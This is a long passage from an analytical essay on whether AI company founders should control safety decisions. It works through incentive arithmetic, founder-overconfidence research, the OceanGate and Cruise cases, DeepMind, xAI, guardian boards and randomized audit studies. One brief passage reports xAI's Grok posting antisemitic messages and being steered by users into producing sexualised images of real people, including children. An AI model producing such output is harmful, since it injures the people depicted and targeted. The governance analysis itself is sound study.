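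Independent review would barely weaken the argument from authority, because a founder whose decisions are reviewed can still move engineers and computing power. The company also keeps the founder's knowledge, although a reviewer who understands less might block a safe model, which is a real drawback of giving the reviewer the power to block models. The argument from cost supports cheaper review, and it weakens as the company grows.

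Adding a reviewer could blur accountability. A founder might check less carefully because a reviewer comes next, and the reviewer might assume that the founder has already checked. Rickover said that you can share responsibility with others but "your portion is not diminished". This is a rule about blame and doesn't guarantee how people will behave, but a company can adopt it by stating that a reviewer's approval never excuses the founder.

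Rickover thought that people who owned their work still needed review. He said in the same 1982 speech that all work should have an independent and impartial check, and in 1979 he called the man in charge a trustee for the government, not an owner. O'Neill believed that leaders own safety, but he also wanted health care organisations to be required to publish their infections, medication errors and injuries every day. The PRA holds that individual accountability doesn't replace a board's duty to oversee the firm.

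The arguments do support one freedom for founders, the freedom to stop. If a founder halts a training run or delays a release without asking anyone, the worst likely result is lost time and money. If a founder releases a model's weights by mistake, the company can't get them back. So a founder should be able to stop without permission, but someone independent should examine a decision to go ahead. The arguments don't settle whether that person needs a veto or only a guaranteed hearing.

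Of the six jobs, a founder is well placed to answer for testing because they can supply the staff and computing power. They should also lead the response to incidents, because waiting for approval could make the damage worse and the response can be reviewed afterward. They can answer for the accuracy of reports to governments and the public, as long as they can't suppress them. Their knowledge makes them useful in drafting capability thresholds, but they should need someone else's agreement to loosen one.

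Handling staff concerns is the part of safety least suited to a founder. A worker at Alcoa could call O'Neill at home about a manager who ignored a hazard, and O'Neill had the power to get it fixed. But calling him didn't help if the complaint was about O'Neill himself.

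## Can founders judge their own safety decisions?

Founders may be poor judges of their own decisions to release a model. They profit from the release, may believe in the model more than the evidence warrants, and influence what everyone else hears about it. There may also be nobody who can replace them if they get the decision wrong.

### What a release is worth to the founder

Suppose a founder owns 20% of an AI company worth $1 billion. Releasing a new model would add $200 million to the company's value. But there is a 1% chance that criminals will use the model in an attack that destroys the company and does $50 billion of harm to other people.

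| | If all goes well (99%) | If disaster strikes (1%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | +$40 million | −$200 million | +$37.6 million |
| Other shareholders | +$160 million | −$800 million | +$150.4 million |
| Outsiders | 0 | −$50 billion | −$500 million |
| Everyone together | +$200 million | −$51 billion | −$312 million |

The founder expects to gain about $40 million (99% of $40 million) and lose $2 million (1% of $200 million), so the release looks very attractive to them. The other shareholders, including any investor with a board seat, also expect a net gain. The table leaves out any benefit to customers. If that benefit were worth more than $312 million, the release would be worth the risk overall, though the benefits and harms may fall on different people.

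More generally, let p be the chance of disaster, G the value the release adds, V the company's value today and H the harm to outsiders. Shareholders gain on average if (1 − p)G is greater than pV, that is, if p is below G / (G + V). In the example this is 200 / 1,200, or about 17%. For shareholders and outsiders together to gain on average, p has to be below G / (G + V + H), which is 200 / 51,200, or about 0.4%. The founder can therefore profit from taking about 43 times as much risk as would make sense for everyone together. Giving the founder more shares wouldn't narrow this gap, because it would increase their gains and losses in the same proportion.

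The gap widens when a company is running out of money. If the company were worth only $100 million and the release would still add $200 million, its shareholders would gain on average at any risk below two-thirds.

Making the company legally liable does little to change the founder's incentives. The company would owe $50 billion, but it would be worth nothing after the attack, and shareholders ordinarily lose no more than their investment, which the table already counts. Personal liability also does little unless the founder is extremely rich. Standing to lose another $100 million, for example, lowers their expected gain by only $1 million. A disaster would have to cost them a further $3.76 billion before the release stopped being attractive.

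Compulsory insurance would work better, because the company would pay before anything went wrong. At a fair price, a policy covering the whole $50 billion would cost $500 million, far more than the release is worth to shareholders. Covering about $19 billion would be enough to cancel their gain. But the insurer would have to work out that the risk is 1%, which may be very hard for a new kind of model.

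The founder may also care about the people the model could hurt, and even modest concern would be enough to stop the release. A founder who minds a dollar of harm to strangers as much as losing eight cents of their own money would weigh $500 million of harm like a $40 million personal loss, and would refuse to release the model.

An outside director without shares has no financial bias towards the release, but she still has to find out whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%, and she has little financial reason to do so. If her fee is $100,000 a year, a 1% chance of losing a year's fee is an expected loss of $1,000, while opposing a founder who controls her seat could cost her the whole fee. She needs another motive, such as professional pride or concern for the public, and somebody has to give her the facts.

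### Confidence and risk

Caring about outsiders only helps if the founder gets the risk roughly right. Suppose the founder in the example cares about strangers as much as about themselves, but thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1% when it is really 1%. They would estimate an expected loss of $50 million for outsiders and an expected gain of about $199 million for shareholders. They would then wrongly release the model, because the expected loss for outsiders is really $500 million.

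There is some evidence that founders tend to be too optimistic. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared founders with hired chief executives at large companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed firms. They measured confidence by the tone of the executives' tweets and earnings-call remarks, their companies' earnings forecasts, and what the executives did with their share options.

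Founders were more confident, according to Outlook Business' *Disposable confidence*. They used fewer negative words, were highly optimistic about earnings and tended to keep an unreasonable number of options, which let an executive buy shares at a fixed price. A cautious executive will usually cash in some options after the share price rises, because their income already depends on the company. Keeping them suggests that the executive believes the price will rise further.

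The forecasts are probably the best of the four measures, because researchers can compare them with what the company later earned. Cheerful tweets might just be marketing. All four measures concern money, though, and someone who overestimates next year's profits may still be careful about explosives or viruses. The companies were also large and successful. The sample excludes founders whose overconfidence ruined their companies early, so the pattern in young companies could be stronger or weaker.

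*Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* looks more directly at behaviour, using a large survey of Chinese chief executives. Firms led by their founders took more risks than firms with hired chief executives, which the study attributes to overconfidence. But the link was weaker when the chief executive also chaired the board, which is evidence against the idea that giving a founder more power always leads to more risk.

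Confidence may also help make founders good at business. Fahlenbrach (2009) found that companies run by their founders invested more in research and development and had unusually high stock returns, which he could not fully explain. Investors might reasonably prefer a bold founder, but stock returns leave out the harm to outsiders, which is by far the largest number in the example.

### OceanGate

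OceanGate was an American company of about 30 people that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023, Titan's carbon-fibre hull failed during a dive, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was the company's co-founder and chief executive.

The U.S. Coast Guard concluded in *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) that the deaths aboard Titan were preventable. It mainly blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection of the vessel. It also criticised a toxic workplace, weak regulation of submersibles and an ineffective process for whistleblowers.

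Rush held most of the positions that might have allowed someone else to stop him. He was OceanGate's chief pilot, primary investor and board secretary, according to the Coast Guard report excerpted in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*. The company's safety manual provided for a director of safety, but investigators could not identify anyone in the post, and several employees assumed Rush held it. OGV Energy reports that all three of the company's directors of engineering said Rush made the engineering decisions himself.

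David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected Titan's first hull and wrote a highly critical report. At a meeting in January 2018, Rush said he had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but Lochridge's views were now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". The company fired him shortly afterwards. Lochridge complained of retaliation to the federal workplace safety agency, but the agency did not investigate promptly. In 2019 the hull turned out to be damaged, and OceanGate built a second one.

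On paper, the manual let a mission director cancel a dive in unsafe conditions. But when equipment failed on a dive to the Titanic in July 2021, Rush overruled the mission director's repeated instructions to drop a tray of weights so that Titan could surface. There were no spare trays for later dives, and he proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours instead. Two months earlier, he had refused to let a pilot surface with a faulty carbon dioxide scrubber until the director of engineering persuaded him.

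OceanGate had something like a capability threshold, a rule that three "strikes", or serious safety issues, should cancel a dive. The investigators found no dive that the company had cancelled under this rule, and former employees had left the scoring to Rush.

Rush also set all the alert thresholds in the system that monitored Titan's hull and opposed an audible alarm, according to The Jerusalem Post. The system still produced data in 2022 that the U.S. Coast Guard thought OceanGate should have acted on. The company also gave passengers a misleading count of Titan's dives, which included 49 by the scrapped first hull. The second hull had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it took passengers to the wreck at 3,840 metres.

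The board did little to correct any of this. Witnesses described meetings at which Rush presented his achievements and announced his plans. One director was a retired Coast Guard admiral, but he had no background in marine safety. The investigators concluded that Rush had deliberately sidelined the board.

OceanGate was short of money. Rush made large personal loans to keep the company going, and the need to make Titan look fully operational to investors affected several decisions about the 2023 dives, according to the Coast Guard's findings (The Washington Times, 2025). In the earlier example, a shortage of money made shareholders willing to accept much more risk.

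The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine Transportation Safety Investigation Report M23A0169* (2026) focuses more on how a small company comes to misjudge danger. The Board found that experts came and went, some leaving because of the hostile response to their safety concerns. By 2023 OceanGate had too little expertise left in engineering and marine operations, and probably could not tell how dangerous that was. The people who remained tended to disregard information that contradicted their assumptions about the hull. Rush's control over information had eventually limited what he could learn.

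The Canadian investigators do not think concentrated power always harms safety, because a leader can compensate by listening to experts who disagree. They list outside review among the main defences against biased judgement, along with an internal safety officer who has resources and direct access to the company's leadership. OceanGate, which wanted to take passengers nearly four kilometres under the sea, had neither. In 2019 it had argued publicly that bringing an outside body up to speed on every innovation before real-world testing was "an anathema to rapid innovation".

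Rush could not answer these criticisms, and the Coast Guard had some incentive to blame him because American regulators had let Titan operate. But its investigators also criticised the regulations, and the Canadians reached a similar view of his power within the company.

### Cruise

Outsiders can miss something important even when founders don't mean to hide it. General Motors owned the self-driving car company Cruise, but co-founder Kyle Vogt was still its chief executive. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to Cruise, the robotaxi hit her, misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

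Cruise then met regulators and played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later found that poor transmission kept some regulators from seeing that part and that Cruise's staff did not mention it aloud. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the firm's finding that Cruise also kept giving the media and public incomplete facts. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

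Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined over 200,000 documents, according to Self Drive News. It concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to deceive regulators, as CBT News reports. But it blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also found that Cruise had fundamentally misunderstood its obligations to the public, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

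Cruise paid for this review, so the finding that it didn't deliberately deceive regulators deserves more caution than the criticisms do. An honest misunderstanding would be just as worrying, because someone who believes regulators have seen the whole video has no reason to check whether they understood it. An AI company could make the same mistake if it sent a government a hundred pages of test results but didn't mention the one bad result when they met.

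Unlike OceanGate, Cruise had overseers who could intervene. California could take away its permits, and General Motors could replace its management. Vogt resigned, and the co-founders and nine other leaders eventually left. The possible fine was only $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024), so losing the permits was probably a much greater punishment.

The power to remove someone is of little use, however, until the people who hold it know what happened. Even then it can be hard to exercise, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The Cruise case is weaker evidence about founder control than about who tells regulators bad news, because General Motors owned the company and a hired chief executive might have handled the meetings just as badly.

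### Cases chosen because they failed

Investigators write reports about companies whose products kill people, but not about founders who overruled an engineer and turned out to be right. This makes it easy to find founders who ignored warnings before a disaster, but hard to tell whether founder control made the disaster more likely.

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies with dangerous products, a dominant founder runs safety at half of them and an independent body reviews it at the other half. Five companies in each half have a disaster, so founder control makes no difference to the failure rate. But someone who studied only the five founder-run disasters would find a dominant founder, and probably a set of ignored warnings, in each one. To learn whether founder control affects the failure rate, they would also have to count the 95 founder-run companies that had no disaster and compare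 the founder-run half with the other half.

Nobody has done this with OceanGate or Cruise. Commercial submersibles had a strong safety record before Titan, according to Marine Industry News, so OceanGate was clearly unusual. But it had a new kind of hull, no outside certification, too little money and a dominant founder, and we can't tell from its record how much each of these contributed.

Collecting more examples of disasters doesn't solve the problem. The consultancy Aerossurance compares OceanGate with Downeast Airlines, whose president intimidated staff before a crash that killed 17 people in 1979. Aerossurance picked this case because it resembled OceanGate, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also compares OceanGate with NASA, which had no founder in charge but still got used to damaged seals on the Space Shuttle before the Challenger disaster.

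The two cases are still useful for learning how self-review can fail. A single well-documented case can also refute a sweeping claim, such as that a founder with enough at stake will always be careful.

### What founders have at stake

The case for founders is stronger than the table suggests. A hired chief executive can move to another company after a few years, while a founder often expects to stay and deal with the consequences. The founder's name is also attached to the product, and the founder may be in danger too. Many people would give up any amount of money to avoid dying or being remembered for thousands of deaths, even though it's hard to imagine a reputation worth $3.76 billion in cash. A founder who feels this way and thinks there is a 1% chance of disaster will not release the model.

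Rush had all of these reasons to be careful. He was OceanGate's primary investor and had also lent it money. He had co-founded the company, was its public face, and was still running it after buying its first submersible in 2009, so he probably wasn't planning a quick exit. Above all, he piloted Titan himself, which put him in more danger than any outside director would have faced. According to GeekWire, he would also have faced a referral for criminal investigation had he survived.

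None of this was enough, most likely because Rush did not think the hull would fail, or at least not on that dive. He may instead have known the danger and accepted it. If he was mistaken, having more at stake could help only if it made him look harder at the evidence. If he accepted the danger, his passengers were relying on the judgement of someone with an unusual appetite for risk. His willingness to get in may have reassured them, but it was evidence only of what he believed about the hull.

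An AI founder usually faces less personal risk than Rush did. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the founder is probably nowhere near the hospital. A worldwide catastrophe would endanger the founder along with everyone else, and most people would have had no say in the decision.

OceanGate is one extreme case, so it doesn't show that reputation and commitment usually fail, and they may make many founders more careful. But a founder who badly wants to avoid disaster still needs a good estimate of how likely it is, and overconfidence distorts the founder's own estimate. Someone else with direct access to the engineers and the test results should therefore estimate the risk, even if the founder makes the final decision. At OceanGate, someone other than Rush would have decided when the hull alarm should go off.

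## Does founder control protect safety from investors?

A founder may be a flawed judge of risk but still a better one than the investors who would otherwise take over. Investors want a return, so they may press the company to sell a model before testing is complete. A founder who cares about safety would refuse, but investors with enough votes could overrule the founder or appoint a chief executive who would agree. On this view, founders need votes that investors cannot override.

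Founder control protects safety from investors only if investors press for risky releases, votes are enough to resist them, and the founder, or whoever inherits the founder's votes, still wants to resist.

### Pressure that votes don't stop

Venture capital firms usually invest in stages, Weiss explains, so their leverage grows as the start-up spends what it has. If an existing investor refuses to invest again, other investors may take that as a warning and stay away. An investor could therefore make the next payment conditional on the start-up releasing its product early. Weiss offers this as a hypothetical, so it shows how investors could apply pressure but not how often they do.

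Large technology companies have a different kind of leverage, because they often supply computing power as well as money. Deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture arms in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims, such as early access to a start-up's technology. An investor with strategic aims might push for access to a half-tested model even if the release lost money.

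In Weiss's example, whoever controls the company cares only about a product's net value to society. A safety feature would raise that value by 10, but an investor threatens to stop funding the company unless it releases the product now, without the feature.

| Value without the feature | Value with it | Decision if left alone | Decision under pressure | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
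| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | No release | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without it | 10 |

More generally, suppose the product is worth V without the feature and the feature adds b. Society loses nothing from the pressure if V is below −b, V + b if V is between −b and 0, and b if V is above 0. The loss is greatest when the product is good enough that a conscientious person would rather release it without the feature than not release it.

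A founder with 71% of the votes would face the same choice as Weiss's independent guardian, because the investor is threatening to withhold money. The founder's votes can prevent a dismissal or an order to release the model, but they can't make anyone pay for another year of research. SSI's reported $8 billion probably protects it better against this threat than any voting arrangement could.

A famous founder also has leverage that doesn't depend on votes. Investors often back a start-up because of its founders, and their stake could be worth very little if those founders left. But a founder can threaten to leave to get a model released as well as to hold it back.

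### How founders lose the board

Votes matter more when investors want to replace the founder, and investors in ordinary start-ups often gain the power to do that. Fan and Nguyen cite NetScaler, where the venture firm Sequoia eventually owned 60% of the company and the founder owned 3%.

The best evidence on how board control usually changes comes from *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025), which traced the directors of 7,780 venture-backed start-ups between 2002 and 2017. At the first financing, founders and other executives held most of the board seats in 47% of companies. After the second, 36% had shared control, meaning that neither side had a majority and independent directors could break a tie. By the fourth, investors controlled 62% of boards. The study groups hired executives with founders, so a founder may not control a board that it classes as entrepreneur-controlled.

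The typical board after the second financing has two executives, two investors and one independent director. Ewens and Malenko think the independent director is there mainly to mediate. Companies were 19% more likely to have an independent director with a deciding vote if an early investor had a record of replacing chief executives, which is when founders have most reason to fear being replaced.

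On a board of two founders, two investors and one independent director, the independent director could cast the deciding vote if the founders wanted to delay a model over safety and the investors wanted to release it. But if the founders also wanted the release, she would be outvoted four to one. Founders and investors may well agree, since both stand to profit.

Founders have also become harder to outvote. After the second financing round, investors controlled 60% of boards at start-ups first financed in 2003, but about 25% at those first financed in 2013. Ewens and Malenko link this to founders' stronger bargaining position. When cloud computing made certain kinds of company cheaper to start after 2006, investors became less likely to control those companies' boards.

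AI labs don't fit this pattern neatly. They need enormous amounts of capital, which should give investors more control, but investors also compete to back a few celebrated researchers, which gives founders more. Mira Murati's reported majority on the Thinking Machines board suggests that a founder's fame can outweigh the company's need for money. However, Ewens and Malenko's data stop in 2017 and cover who controlled boards, not whether the companies' products were safe.

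### Supervoting companies as they age

Founder control may suit a young company better than an old one. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) studied 8,277 American companies that listed their shares between 1980 and 2019, of which 695 had supervoting shares when they listed. It matched 563 of these with companies in the same industry that had ordinary shares, were similar in size and profitability, and had listed within two years of them.

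Tobin's Q measures a company's market value relative to its assets. At the end of the year of listing, it averaged 3.20 for the supervoting companies and 2.81 for the companies they were paired with, a difference of about 14%. The premium then faded and became a discount after about seven to nine years. The initial premium was largest where a relatively young founder still helped run the company.

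One possible explanation is that the founder's vision matters less as the company matures, while the founder's interests diverge from those of the other shareholders. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founder owns 20 with ten votes each and 20 ordinary shares with one vote each. The founder has 40% of the company and 79% of the votes. Selling the ordinary shares would leave the founder with 20% of the company but still 71% of the votes. The founder would then bear half as much of the loss from a bad decision, but have nearly as much power to make it.

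Cremers and colleagues warn that companies choose their own voting structure. Highly valued companies may simply have been better able to insist on supervoting shares, and their high valuations may have faded for other reasons. A high share price also doesn't mean that a product is safe.

Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that founders will give up control when it stops being useful. Only about 20% of the supervoting companies moved to equal votes within ten years. If a founder owns 10% of a company and equal votes would make it worth $1 billion more, the founder gains $100 million but may lose control. Cremers and colleagues see a case for letting the other shareholders vote on ending the arrangement seven years after listing. That could be very late for an AI company, which may train dangerous models long before it lists. Ending the arrangement would also hand control to investors,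 whose influence was the reason for giving the founder extra votes. A time limit on founder control therefore helps safety only if someone other than investors gets power over safety decisions.

### DeepMind's search for autonomy

A sale can end founder control long before any time limit does. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. They asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. Google agreed to create one but did not publicly name its members.

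The founders then spent years trying to gain more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like a non-profit's because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google refused. Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

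The founders got a review body, but most of its members worked for Google, which stood to profit from DeepMind's research. This supports the case for founder votes, since founders who have sold their company can ask for limits but can't insist on them. It is weaker evidence that those votes protect safety, because the dispute was over who would control future AI, not over a particular model that Google wanted to release and the founders thought dangerous. Hassabis also kept a great deal of influence after the sale, and has led Google's combined AI research group since 2023.

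### xAI and the founder's commitment

Elon Musk had the control over xAI that DeepMind's founders lacked. He had also publicly expressed worries about AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he incorporated xAI in Nevada the same month. Weiss notes that it was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation.

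That status lasted little more than a year. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to Nevada records, xAI had given it up by 9 May 2024. The company did not announce the change at the time and does not appear to have explained it. It is therefore unclear whether Musk gave up the commitment on his own or agreed to a request from investors, whom he was supposed to resist.

xAI's later safety record is poor. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the system's instructions. Within days it released Grok 4 without a model card. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, some of them children. Authorities in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. The company also received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's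 2026 index.

Losing benefit status probably didn't cause these failures, since a controlling founder chooses the directors with or without it. Nobody can say how xAI would have behaved if its investors had been in charge, though they might have been more careful, if only to avoid scandal. But xAI shows that a founder can warn about AI, keep control and still run a company that releases models carelessly.

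Musk still controls xAI, which no longer has public-benefit status and is now part of SpaceX. According to Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, SpaceX's listing documents give Musk and other insiders shares with ten votes each, and give Musk a clear majority of the votes. SpaceX also planned to use exemptions that would let it operate without an independent board. Whitehead objects to relying on one person's judgement as the last line of defence, but she concedes that most of the banks that failed in the financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper.

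Other founders have held out under pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense at great commercial risk, while OpenAI did not visibly do so. A commentary on LexBlog, a legal publishing site, attributes the difference to the conviction of the companies' leaders, since OpenAI had the more elaborate governance. But the pressure came from a government, not from investors, and two companies are too few to separate the effect of conviction from that of their other differences. Even if the commentary is right, it supports relying on one particular leader more than it supports founder control in general. Supervoting shares can pass to an heir, or to a buyer if the charter allows it, and the new owner may not share the founder's convictions.

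### Giving guardians power over investors

A company can also protect safety from investors by giving the deciding power to people who are neither investors nor founders. Weiss calls this "aligned structuring". The company arranges its control, profits and legal form to put the public interest before profit, and it may appoint outside guardians to make sure the public interest stays first.

Guardians have some clear advantages over a founder with supervoting shares. They have no stake in the company, and if they choose their own successors, neither investors nor founders can replace them. They can object when founders and investors agree, a situation in which neither a founder's votes nor a tie-breaking director helps. They can also outlast the founder. Weiss accepts that people in this position are less conflicted than managers who want profits, and that society is better off for it.

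He mostly doubts that guardians would make better decisions overall, since founders usually know more about the technology. This knowledge matters most when the danger is obvious but the system is hard to understand. If a company built an AI system to control nuclear missiles, anyone could see that losing control of the system would be a catastrophe, but it would be hard to judge whether that could happen. Guardians might also block a safe product because they suspected that money had biased the founders' advice.

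Outside oversight has drawbacks for the company too. Investors may demand cheaper shares if outsiders can veto a sale, and founders may put less into a company that can dismiss them over a debatable safety judgement. Star founders can usually raise money anyway, but an ordinary start-up might struggle. Weiss suggests that professional guardians could serve several companies, which would make them cheaper.

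Some companies also cap investors' profits to make them less eager for a risky release. Weiss doubts that this has much effect. A corporate investor may care more about selling computing power to the start-up than about its shares in the company. A cap can even make investors less willing to give up money today for a safer product, because they have less to gain from future growth.

He concludes that aligned structuring is fragile but still has some value. It is most likely to work where the company doesn't depend heavily on any one investor or founder, the guardians are unusually capable, and the technology is mature enough for outsiders to understand. A young AI lab may have plenty of money, but it usually depends on its founders and its technology is new.

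I think the objection that guardians lack technical knowledge is much stronger against those who direct research than against those who can only delay a release. Someone who can't tell whether a model is dangerous may still be able to tell that its testing is incomplete.

### Ben & Jerry's risk

The usual worry is that guardians will give in to investors and do too little to protect the mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that guardians may also do too much, harming both the investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have given guardians power over investors whose interests were sharply at odds with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

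Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, the founders of Ben & Jerry's, kept control through supervoting shares after the company went public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and in 2000 Unilever bought the company. The founders' votes could not protect its social mission after the sale, so Unilever agreed to a special board. Nine of the board's 11 seats belonged to independent directors who elected one another. These directors were responsible for the social mission and the brand's integrity, while Unilever chose the chief executive and ran the finances and operations.

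For about two decades, the two sides kept their disputes private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. In July 2021, it announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because it objected to sales in the occupied territories. Several American states sold Unilever securities, and the board and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, an outcome the directors opposed but had helped bring about.

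Unilever also lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, and its chief executive resigned. The boycott may not have caused all of this. For example, many investors reacted badly in January 2022 to Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for GSK's consumer health business.

Fried and Reiter think guardians who cost investors money but advance the mission are doing their job. The arrangement fails when guardians harm both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors did when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic lets a large enough majority of shareholders remove its guardians. This "kill switch", as Fried and Reiter call it, limits the damage guardians can do but also makes them more likely to do too little. Investors could use it when the guardians' decisions cost them most, which may be when the public most needs those decisions.

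Fried and Reiter are careful about how far their evidence goes. They do not claim that guardians always fail, and they say they don't know whether OpenAI's are good for society on balance. They also recognise that guardians could be valuable in AI, because governments struggle to regulate such a fast-moving technology. But they expect few companies to adopt guardians voluntarily, and warn that rivals without them would take the opportunities a cautious company gave up. A cautious founder would have the same problem. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

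Two troubled companies can't show how often guardians fail, and the Ben & Jerry's case is an odd guide to AI safety. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott had little to do with the company's historical mission, which centred on matters such as sustainability and farming. A written list of the decisions that guardians may block would reduce the risk of guardians acting outside the mission. The Ben & Jerry's directors also depended on Unilever to carry out their policy, since Unilever controlled operations. A guardian who must approve a model before its release would not need the company's help in the same way, though a founder or investor could still threaten to leave or withdraw funding.

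## Does independent oversight improve safety in other industries?

Factories, banks and hospitals have worked with outside auditors, inspectors and review boards for decades, so researchers can study whether oversight made them safer. But simply comparing companies that have oversight with companies that don't can give badly wrong answers.

Suppose an inspector has time to visit 100 of 200 factories. She picks the 100 most dangerous, where 10 in every 100 workers are injured each year, compared with 4 in every 100 at the rest. Her visits cut injuries there by a tenth, to 9 in every 100 workers. Someone who then compares the two groups will find 9 injuries per 100 workers at the inspected factories and 4 at the others, and may conclude that inspections more than double the injury rate.

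This mistake is called reverse causation, because the danger attracted the inspector and not the other way round. A comparison can also mislead because of an omitted cause, something that affects both oversight and safety. For example, a cautious chief executive might hire independent reviewers and also buy safer machines, and the reviewers would then get credit for safety gains that came from the machines. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that standard statistical comparisons of American workplaces can be highly inaccurate because many inspections follow an accident or a complaint.

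Random selection deals with both problems. If a lottery determines which factories the inspector visits, those factories will on average be no more dangerous and no better managed than the rest.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) is the study that comes closest to testing independence itself. It reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

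In 1996, Gujarat began requiring its more polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify them for inaccurate reports. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

But the plant still chose and paid the auditor, so it could look for a lenient one, and a reputation for leniency brought an auditor more work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

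Duflo and colleagues studied all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
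4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely their readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, were 73% of the auditors' readings but only 19% of the colleges'. The auditors were apparently inventing results that would satisfy the law and still look plausible.

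Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Better auditors do not explain the improvement, because 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the second year, and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new one.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Water pollution fell most clearly, while air pollution did not change significantly. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

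Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they risked the most severe penalties from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, but in over 70% when they found one at more than ten times the limit. The average reduction falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings, from a few very dirty plants under the old system, count for less, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

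The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. But the bonus alone may not have made honesty profitable. The researchers estimated that taking the readings properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not taking them, while an auditor who skipped them and fell from the highest pay rate to the lowest would lose only 17,500. Auditors probably also feared losing future assignments or their certification.

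Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. A plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. Checks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient would still get work. And random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit.

The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, and its benefits were very tentatively estimated at $7,300. But it ran for only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had lasted longer. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

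### Workplace inspections in the United States

Government inspectors have an advantage over Gujarat's auditors because the companies they inspect don't choose or pay them. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared each of 409 randomly inspected Californian workplaces with a similar one that the state's safety agency had not inspected.

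The workplaces were in industries with high injury rates, and each had at least ten employees. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

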